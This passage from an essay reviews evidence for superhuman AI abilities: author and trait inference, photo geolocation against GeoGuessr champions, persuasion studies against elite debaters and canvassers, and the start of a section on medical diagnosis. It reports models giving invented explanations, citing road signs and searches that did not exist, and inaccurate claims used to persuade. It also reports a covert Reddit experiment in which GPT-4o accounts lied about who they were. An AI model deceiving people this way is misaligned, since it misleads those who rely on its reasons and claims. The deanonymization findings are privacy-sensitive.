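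This evidence is weak compared with the other tests. Claude wrote the post's summary of ChessBench, and it adopted the blogger's interpretation only after he had argued with it at length. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra. The small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained only on chess games reached ratings of about 1500. The ratings come from different opponents and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that predicting text doesn't prevent moderately good chess. The low rating, and the unevenness it reflects, probably arose because developers of general models have had little reason to work on chess.

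Researchers call this pattern "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that capabilities vary so much between tasks and contexts that no single measure can capture them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that this matters to users because they often can't tell in advance where a model is weak. If a model gets 99% of answers right on 95 kinds of question and 20% on the other five, its average is about 95%, but someone who doesn't know which five kinds to avoid has to check every answer. Such errors are harmless in chess, where an illegal move is obvious, but a wrong drug dose is harder to notice in an otherwise excellent treatment plan.

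### A criterion for "broad"

A usable criterion has to deal with averages that hide losses, with the vagueness of "most tasks", and with weak spots that nobody expected. The following one does so for a single ability:

An ability is broad if the model beats the best people in at least 90% of the parts of a range that the testers described in advance and is not clearly worse than ordinary practitioners in any of the other parts.

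Each part of the range is a combination of topic, people and conditions. For medical diagnosis, one part might be heart disease in older women seen in a clinic without a scanner. Describing the range in advance stops anyone from dropping the parts where the model lost. It also sets the scope of the claim. A lead across all of cardiology is broad within cardiology, but it isn't evidence about psychiatry. The 90% figure is a convention, and a tester can use 80% instead if they choose it before seeing the results.

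Nobody can test every part, but a random sample is enough to check the 90% requirement. A model that led in only 90% of the parts would lead in every part of a random sample of ten 35% of the time (0.9^10), so ten wins out of ten prove little. It would lead in every part of a random sample of thirty only 4% of the time (0.9^30), so thirty clear wins out of thirty are good evidence that the true share is above 90%. A sample of thirty can still easily miss a rare weak spot, so to check the ban on bad failures, testers should ask critics to look for the parts where the model is most likely to fail, and test those as well.

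To measure coverage, testers need to count the abilities in which the model outperforms experts in that particular ability. To test for a general ability, they would also need to include kinds of task that neither they nor the developers had in mind when the model was trained. If testers can compare the model only with ordinary professionals, they can still use the same procedure, but it can show only that the model is broadly better than ordinary professionals.

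## Identifying authors, personal traits and places from small clues

When eggsyntax asked for an example of a superhuman ability, he mentioned "truesight" but set it aside. This is the informal name for a language model's ability to tell who wrote a text, or what its author is like, from clues the author left by accident. He regarded it as just a corollary of next-token prediction and knew of no conclusive comparison with people.

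The forum post *Truesight* describes a typical case. A user shows a model one paragraph, and the model replies that the author is not a native English speaker, probably comes from northern Europe, works in finance and wrote on a phone. Such inferences help a model predict text because an economist and a high-school student would continue the same sentence differently.

People valued this ability long before language models existed. Detectives wanted to know who wrote a ransom note, and literary scholars have argued for centuries over who wrote anonymous plays. Working out where a photograph was taken is a closely related skill. In 1906 Frederick Cook claimed the first ascent of Denali and offered a photograph he said showed the summit, but it later turned out to show a different mountain.

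Other people fear this ability because a few traits can be enough to identify someone who posts under a false name about an illness or an employer. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, describes a craze in April 2025 for uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the place. In its survey, only 5.8% of published work dealt with this kind of indirect inference.

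### Traits of Reddit users

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles. The models had to infer eight traits, including age, sex, income and location, from what each user had written. In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

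The researchers created the answer key by reading the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, and kept the 1,066 labels they were at least quite certain of. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of these labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex, at about 98%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. The researchers described this as close to human performance, at 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time.

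The evidence that models save time and money is convincing, but the accuracy comparison could not have shown a model outperforming people. The human labels were the answer key, so people scored 100% by definition. If the labellers had been right about 90% of the traits and a model had been right about all of them, the model would have agreed with the labellers 90% of the time and scored 10 points lower than they did.

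The labellers also had more information than GPT-4, since they could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases. They needed the forum's name for 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 got many of these from the text alone, so it may have been better than people at reading the comments. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second group of people who saw only the text, and a record of the users' real traits.

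GPT-4 did better on cases where the labellers had needed a search engine, such as the mention of a local drink, than on cases that needed more reasoning but no search. This suggests that its strength lay in broad knowledge, since a model trained on text about thousands of towns can recognise a drink that most people would have to look up. That knowledge also makes the clues hard to remove. After a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

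Staab and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on data from PAN, a yearly competition whose texts come with independent labels for traits such as sex and age. GPT-4 beat all earlier methods by a wide margin, but those methods were computer programs, not people.

### Naming the author

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by pasting in a text and asking who wrote it. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was the first to get every answer right. Megan McArdle, a columnist at the Washington Post, ran the same test with her own unpublished writing, which the model could not have memorized. Claude named her from 1,132 words of an unfinished science-fiction novel, and from even less of her eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some of the more specific biographical details.

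Both anecdotes involve women who have published a great deal under their own names. If a model guesses from a short list of well-known journalists whenever it sees polished American prose, it will sometimes be right without recognizing the writer's style. A tester could check for this by including texts by unknown writers and counting how often the model attributes them to columnists. The eulogy may also have contained details about the writer's family, which can identify her regardless of style.

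The natural human comparison is an editor who has worked with McArdle for years and might recognise the author from only a few paragraphs. A model could still recognise far more writers than any editor can, but that would be an advantage only in breadth.

Investigators who unmask an anonymous account use every clue they can find, not just writing style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this. They removed the direct identifiers from the data of 338 people who had openly linked an account on the forum Hacker News to their professional profile. Their system correctly named 67% of these people, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts are easier to identify than people who are hiding.

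The comparison with people is again the weak part. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the work could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't test investigators on the same profiles in this experiment. They also don't claim superhuman ability. They think the models use the same signals that a skilled investigator would recognise, but at a lower cost. That is enough to endanger privacy, since most anonymous users were safe only because nobody would spend hours identifying them.

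### o3 and the GeoGuessr players

Photographs are easier to study, because the right answer is a point on a map and a large community already competes at finding it. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a random scene from Google Street View and mark where they think it is. The company doesn't publish its scoring rule, but players have worked out a formula:

score = 5000 × e^(−10d / D)

Here d is the distance between the guess and the true place, and D is about 14,917 km on the world map. A guess that is 100 km away scores about 4,676 points, and a guess that is 1,000 km away scores about 2,558.

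In spring 2025 Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player rated just below the game's top division, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 won narrowly on points, although Patterson made the better guess in three rounds. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 named all five countries correctly and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the location.

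Digital photographs often carry hidden data, including the coordinates where they were taken. Patterson tested whether o3 relied on this data by inserting false coordinates. One set pointed to Bangkok, and o3 detected that it didn't match a scene from the Andes. But five rounds is a very small sample, and several people who later tried Patterson's pictures beat o3's score.

Scott Alexander thought those pictures were too easy because about half of them contained legible place names. For his own test, described in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he used one Street View scene and several old photographs that he had never put online, so o3 couldn't have seen them in training. He took new screenshots of the pictures to remove their metadata and flipped each one left to right to make matching harder.

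| Picture | True place | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks on a mountain | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Right |
| Student's room | Northern California | Ohio, offered as an example |
| Close-up of grass | Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of a brown river | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges |
| Suburban house | Michigan | Minnesota |

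The two successes can't have come from hidden data, and o3 can't have memorized the Nepal picture. The failures came mostly on pictures with few details specific to one place. The Nepal picture may also have been easier than it looks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader suspected that o3 was mainly good at tourist spots, and o3 gave the right mountain only as its third guess for a poor private photograph of Mount Olympus.

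Alexander doubted that any person could have worked out where his picture of rocks was taken. A commenter replied that the well-known GeoGuessr player Rainbolt makes equally good guesses in a few seconds while talking about something else. The commenter also objected that o3 seemed to be searching the internet, which GeoGuessr players don't normally do. Neither Alexander nor the commenter had given the pictures to a top player.

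### Later tests with professional players

It is now easy to show that models beat casual players at identifying places. *GeoAgent* (2026) compared six models with six volunteers, who had beginner to intermediate experience and played 380 rounds. The volunteers' average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km. *GeoAgent* claims only that leading models do better than non-experts.

In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger players, all from the top 0.01%. Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, named the right country 97.3% of the time, and the other two players scored 96.7% and 90.0%. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2%, beating one of the three.

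The percentages suggest that each player answered for 150 scenes and each model for 500. If the two sets were equally hard, the standard error of the champion's 6.1-point lead is

√(0.973 × 0.027 / 150 + 0.912 × 0.088 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The conditions favoured the players a little, because they sometimes used a compass that the models didn't have. Talreja and colleagues conclude that people are still ahead by a small margin, which probably depends on the set-up.

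The researchers also asked for the evidence behind each guess. On a 100-point scale, agreement between the models' lists of clues and the experts' lists was at least 12 points lower than agreement among the experts. This measure again treats the experts' answers as correct, so a model would have lost points for noticing a good clue they had missed. But some of the models' explanations were plainly false, citing road signs that weren't in the picture and Google Maps searches that the models had no means of making. An investigator who has to defend a location in court needs evidence that others can check, and a correct guess with invented reasons doesn't provide it.

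The most demanding comparison uses 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 models turn, zoom and move through the same Street View locations, and recorded the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round. The table gives the best model's results, with each average score converted to a distance by the formula.

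| | Average score | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Better finalist in each round | 4,770 | 70 km |
| Claude Opus 4.8, normal test | 4,352 | 207 km |
| With web search | 4,551 | 140 km |
| With twice as many steps | 4,594 | 126 km |
| Without moving from the starting point | 4,646 | 110 km |

In the normal test the software ran offline and hid all coordinates and labels, so models could not use hidden data or web search. The finals had been broadcast, so a model might have learned the answers from them. To check, Mao and colleagues added 80 places that had never appeared in a public competition. Nineteen of the 23 models scored higher on those than on the finals, whereas memorising the finals would have had the opposite effect. A model may still have seen some of the Street View pictures themselves.

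Mao and colleagues call the human score a reference point, not a matched comparison. The finalists had one minute per round and a map to click on. The model had up to 40 steps but had to state its coordinates without a map. Taking the better of two finalists' guesses also raises the human score. If each finalist independently scored 4,900 in half the rounds and 4,400 in the other half, each would average 4,650, but the better guess would average 4,775. On these invented figures, Opus 4.8 without movement would be level with a single finalist. However, picking the model's best result from several conditions raises the model's score in the same way.

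Many of the other models did badly for reasons unrelated to geography. Across all 23 models, nearly half of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. The list also doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, so humans may no longer lead.

The models' skill is also uneven. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models and found scores up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. In Mao and colleagues' test, the five models best at naming places identified the country in more than 80% of cases but the street in fewer than half. No model correctly answered more than 35% of the questions that required it to find, read or count something out of view.

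### What would settle it

For photographs, eggsyntax's complaint is largely out of date, because by late 2026 researchers had compared models with world-class players. The players were still slightly ahead of the models tested. The complaint still applies to all the text studies described here, because none of them tested skilled people and a model on the same texts with an independent answer key.

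In a decisive test of traits, several hundred volunteers would supply unpublished writing and state their age, income and home town. Experienced investigators and a model would see the same text and have the same access to the web. With 400 texts, a model that got 90% of locations right would be about two standard errors ahead of an investigator who got 85%. In a test of authorship, the investigators and the model would choose from the same long list of candidates after studying samples of each one's published work. The candidates would all write about the same subjects, so that only style could identify them.

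The photographic version of the test needs new private photos, with the metadata removed, from regions that the testers choose in advance. The testers would score several champions separately, give them as much time as they wanted, and give the model a map.

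## Persuasion in conversation

Researchers have tested language models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers at changing people's minds, though nobody has yet tested one against skilled investigators at working out who wrote a text. Persuasion easily meets the condition of independent value. Teachers in ancient Greece charged for lessons in it, and charities, political campaigns and law firms now pay people who are good at it. A simple form of persuasion is also easy to measure. A researcher asks people for their view before and after a conversation, and compares the change with the change among people nobody tried to persuade.

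### Comparisons with ordinary people

Until recently, the evidence suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. They put the results on a common scale:

g = (model's average result − people's average result) / standard deviation

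The combined effect size (g) was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, this would be a difference of half a point.

The studies differed too much for this average to be very informative. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation among the results to real differences between the studies. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write a single short message, while others let newer models hold a conversation. One of the conversational studies, by Salvi and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with human persuaders and had 900 participants. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4's odds of success were 81.2% higher than a person's when it had personal information about its opponent and the person had none. If the odds were otherwise even, an increase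 of that size would give GPT-4 a success rate of 64.4%.

Most of the human persuaders in this research were crowd workers, who often made little effort. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying human persuaders for success. Participants took a quiz of ten questions with two options each and earned money for right answers. A persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them about each question and tried to steer them to an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Participants chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a person. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5 points).

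Even with a bonus, the human persuaders wrote only 14 words per question on average, compared with Claude's 70. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, apparently because participants noticed that Claude sometimes argued for wrong answers. Overall, a second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people.

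Experienced debaters did better against an earlier model. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 of them in 100 Oxford-style debates. It won 51.2% of the debates and came sixth among the 21 contestants. However, the raters judged who had argued better, which doesn't show whether the debates changed their minds. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) bases the claim in its title on an even less direct test, in which the system won simulated rounds before an automated judge.

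### Against champions and canvassers

The best evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers at Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

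The first three experiments measured attitudes. A participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, such as that the UK should keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The rating was the average of three answers on scales from 0 to 100. Software then connected the participant at random with a person or a model for a typed conversation. The conversation ran for two to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant rated the statement again.

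A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something neutral and non-political. People often answer a question a little differently the second time, and the control group shows how much of the change has nothing to do with persuasion. The persuasive effect is therefore

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

with adjustments for the participants' initial ratings, the issue and the number of conversations they had already had. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study.

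The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders and tested one group again after coaching. The weakest were ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For the second group, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 such workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top 10% to the main experiment. The third group were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions and eleven continental champions. The fourth were canvassers from a British firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

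| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay and preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12, none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140, issues known a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30, about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
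| Coached debaters | 43 | £30, about 16 hours of paid preparation and 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All groups except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners earned a further bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, based on how they did compared with the AI. The debaters voted on which positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone argued for those positions. These are far better conditions than people had in earlier studies.

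The AI still moved people about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. Each of the AI's five leads is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest, over the coached debaters, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 5.7 points. Slightly more people dropped out in some conditions than in others, but the AI remained ahead when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

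The coached debaters were the elite debaters, returning for the second experiment. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which is small enough to be due to chance.

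### Did anyone beat the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, because averages can hide exceptional individuals. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, as the 43 coached debaters each had one from before the coaching and one from after. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

This sounds like 318 separate defeats, but the method makes extreme estimates very unlikely. An elite debater held about 18 conversations, and attitudes vary so much from one participant to the next that an average over 18 of them is unreliable. Statisticians deal with this through shrinkage, which pulls each person's result towards the average of the group:

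estimate = group average + w × (own average − group average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the spread of true skill within the group, and s is the standard error of the person's own average. If people in the group differ greatly in skill, or if each has held many conversations, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the person's own result. If they differ little and each result is noisy, w is close to 0.

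For the elite debaters, the statistical model found no spread in skill at all. The researchers substituted 0.7 points, the spread for the human groups taken together. Suppose that a debater's own average has a standard error of 4 points. Then w = 0.49 / (0.49 + 16), or about 0.03. If this debater moved people by 20 points on average, far more than the AI did, the estimate would still be only

8.3 + 0.03 × (20 − 8.3) ≈ 8.7

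The published maximum belongs to a coached debater and is only 0.2 points above the average for coached debaters, 9.7, which suggests that the effect was strong.

Shrinkage is a sound way to predict how a person would do in future, because most very high results in a small sample are partly luck. But with shrinkage, the 318 estimates mainly reflect one finding, that skill varied little within each group. In a second analysis without shrinkage, which is more informative about individuals, 3 of the 318 results were significantly higher than the AI's by the usual 5% standard. Chance alone would produce about 16 if every persuader were exactly as good as the AI.

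There is no good evidence that any of these people beat the AI, and the three highest results are probably luck. But these results don't prove that nobody could beat it. If nearly everyone is several points worse than the AI, chance should produce fewer than 16 such results, so one of the three could be real. A few hundred new conversations for each of the top scorers would settle the question. The researchers calculate that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the AI. This assumes that skill follows a normal distribution, even at the extremes, where the data contain almost nobody.

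### Words per minute

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in less than a second. The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Participants who talked to a debater therefore spent much of the conversation waiting, while those who talked to the AI could spend that time reading arguments.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by delaying the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and adjusting its instructions each day until its messages averaged about 51 words. These changes reduced its effect by 4.2 points. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

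The AI's entire lead over the best human group therefore depended on writing more in the same time. The lead is still real, since speed is part of what a model can do. But it doesn't show that the AI found arguments no debater could think of, or that it understood its listeners better than a debater did. Message for message, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion. That is a high standard, because the slowed AI's effect of roughly 9.7 points was still larger than those of the canvassers and the tournament winners, although those groups took part in other experiments.

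The rules of the chat also made typing speed matter more than it often does. The software disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could insert text from a chatbot, and stopped human persuaders from typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker who texts voters may have a file of prepared answers, and a debater who had spent two weeks writing 300-word replies to every common objection could paste one within seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether the AI would beat that debater. This is the most important missing comparison because it would test people with the tools that suit the task.

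Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words helped because they carried more information. An automatic system counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found about 37 for the normal AI and 12 for the slowed one. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was small and not statistically significant.

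The R² of 0.89 overstates the strength of the evidence because it comes from group averages, which are much less noisy than results for individual conversations. The groups that made more claims also wrote more words and probably differed in fluency and organisation. Slowing the AI changed its speed, length and claims at once, so this test cannot separate their effects either. Participants' ratings do fit the explanation. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt.

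The debaters' own figures fit this explanation less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies an increase from about 3.0 to 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 claims in messages of similar length but did no better than the coached debaters. A line through the elite debaters (3 claims, 8.3 points) and the normal AI (37 claims, 13.9 points) gives about 1.5 points for each doubling of the number of claims. By that estimate, the slowed AI should have led the coached debaters by about 2 points, slightly more than the confidence interval allows. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or that something besides the number of claims matters.

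In Liu and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, words such as "completely" and "totally" partly accounted for Claude's advantage, and word count was a less reliable predictor. They interpret this as a sign that expressed conviction persuades people. Their evidence is also correlational, and a quiz with two options leaves less room for detailed evidence than a discussion of immigration does. An experiment that varied the number of facts while holding length and confidence constant could distinguish the two explanations.

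False claims were counted along with true ones. Some of the models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. In an earlier *Science* study, also with Hackenburg as lead author, instructing models to fill their replies with facts made them more persuasive but less accurate. The accuracy of one GPT-4 model fell from 78% to 62%, according to a Bloomberg column that Investor.bg republished as *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*. Part of the difficulty for the debaters may therefore have been plausible statistics that nobody could check within 14 minutes.

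### Donations

People can move a slider on a screen without changing their behavior, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured a choice about real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve.

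Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21 pence per person), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (about 7 pence). The paper's first version gave figures of 17.2 and 6.4 points and described the AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is very uncertain, much more so than the difference between the two effects, because the canvassers' effect in that version had a confidence interval of 0.0 to 12.8 points, and the ratio could be far larger if their true effect is close to zero.

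The result makes it harder to dismiss the attitude experiments as measuring only what people say, but it doesn't show that Claude would be a better fundraiser. In its years working for Save the Children, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, whereas a participant in the experiment was deciding about a pound they had just been given. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts the experimental result but thinks the paper substantially overstates what it means for real donations. That criticism seems right. Canvassers also normally work face to face, and typing may use few of the skills they have practised.

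### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited the participants to answer the same questions again. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, after a median of 10 months for the first two experiments and 5 months for the third. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up.

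The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially, so the fading doesn't show that the AI is less persuasive than people. But any lasting lead must be small. If the AI's remaining effect is 1.9 points and people's is at least zero, the lead is at most 1.9 points. The decay matters less for a campaign in the last week before an election than for a charity that wants monthly donations.

Other studies have found more durable effects over shorter periods. Linch describes an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The experiment had no human persuaders to compare GPT-4 with. A mistaken factual belief may also be easier to change permanently than an opinion about immigration, because people keep hearing arguments about immigration from both sides.

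### Ten issues and 49 groups

The AI led on all ten issues by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and each lead was statistically significant. The issues included returning museum objects, banning social media for under-16s, assisted suicide and a peace deal for Ukraine. Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the participants in 14 ways, by characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology, into 49 groups. The AI had a significant lead in more than 90% of them. The researchers had chosen both the issues and the divisions in advance.

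The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the statement, at 8.7 points for those at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for those at the 75th. This is partly because someone who starts at 85 can move up by at most 15 points. The lead was also a little larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 for those who knew more.

The AI performed consistently across topics and audiences, which most of the other studies did not test. This does not show that it beats the best people across at least 90% of the range. Its leads on single issues and within single groups appear to be over all the human persuaders together, including the laypeople. A 3-point lead over that mixed group might disappear against coached debaters alone. The ten issues were also all policy disputes in one country, argued in English and always from the same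 side.

Persuasion outside the political chat includes a barrister addressing a jury in person, a sales representative visiting the same client for years, and a doctor trying to get a patient to stop smoking. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that strangers may be easier to beat than someone the listener already knows and trusts. Speech would remove much of the AI's advantage in typing speed, since a fluent speaker produces about 150 words a minute and a listener can't take in three times as many. But earlier research found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, so human persuaders may gain less from a face and a voice than one would expect.

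In typed political conversations between strangers, the AI systems were more persuasive than both champion debaters and professional canvassers. This can reasonably be called a clearly demonstrated superhuman ability, provided that "the best people" means the best the researchers could recruit, working without prepared text. The ability is broad within that setting, but the experiments provide no evidence about courtrooms, negotiations or friendships.

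### Attention, and the missing replication

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with experts. Other teams have run related experiments, but with ordinary online participants as the human persuaders. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 alongside people from Prolific, who earned $15 an hour plus $1 for each success. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also recruited its persuaders from Prolific and assigned them answers to argue for. In 48% of cases, the assigned answer contradicted the one the persuader had given.

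Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code, so outsiders can check much of the original analysis. But they released only 24 of the conversations. The AI Security Institute doesn't allow the rest to be shared, partly because other people could use them to train more persuasive models. Outsiders therefore can't count the factual claims again or read how the champions lost.

The published criticism mostly concerns whether the experimental results apply outside the experiment. Linch calls the setting contrived and places present AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between the median person and the median professional. That definition includes building relationships, attracting attention and changing what whole societies regard as normal. This broader definition accounts for much of the disagreement with the paper. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression that AI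 persuasion has had little visible effect than to the experiments. That impression is weak evidence about ability, since a very persuasive system may have few chances to persuade anyone.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, explains why language models have few chances to persuade voters. The participants were paid to sit through the conversation, but a voter can close the window after one line. He thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part, and that models have no obvious advantage at it. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the price of generating text would suggest.

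Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users had not agreed to take part. According to Linch, the accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98% of real users. GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid contractors to rate the same kind of argument. The Zurich test avoids the objection about paid participants, although the forum's users are unusually willing to be persuaded. But the accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Real users might also have been more persuasive if they had invented a suitable life story for every argument, so we can't tell from this test how much of the accounts' success came from the quality of their arguments.

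## Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis is easier to score than persuasion, because a biopsy or the later course of an illness often shows which answer was right. It is also obviously valuable in its own right. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that found the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases. Generalist physicians with access to reference works found it in 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

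### Asking for one finding at a time

Older tests usually gave a model the whole case history at once, often with a list of answers to choose from. A doctor meeting a new patient has neither, so Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which the model also has to investigate the case. The test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint that introduced MAI-DxO, uses hard, instructive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025.

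Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. In one, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low blood oxygen, cloudy areas on his lung scans and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full record, including the diagnosis. It reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request, so it refuses a request for "blood work" but gives the result of a "complete blood count". If the record contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes one up that fits the case. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, but people could tell from this that they were on the wrong track.

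A third model, OpenAI's o3, judges the final answer on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Since o3 was also one of the models taking the test, it might have favoured its own answers. Nori and colleagues had physicians independently grade 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. The physicians disagreed with o3 on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

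MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and software that makes an ordinary language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

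In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted swallowing it, and the panel confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

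### How much the model does alone

Most of MAI-DxO's lead comes from the language model inside it. The table compares accuracy on the journal cases with a short, simple prompt and with the panel. The o3 figures come from the preprint. The others come from two news reports on the *Science* paper: UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* and an article in the business magazine Inc. Russia.

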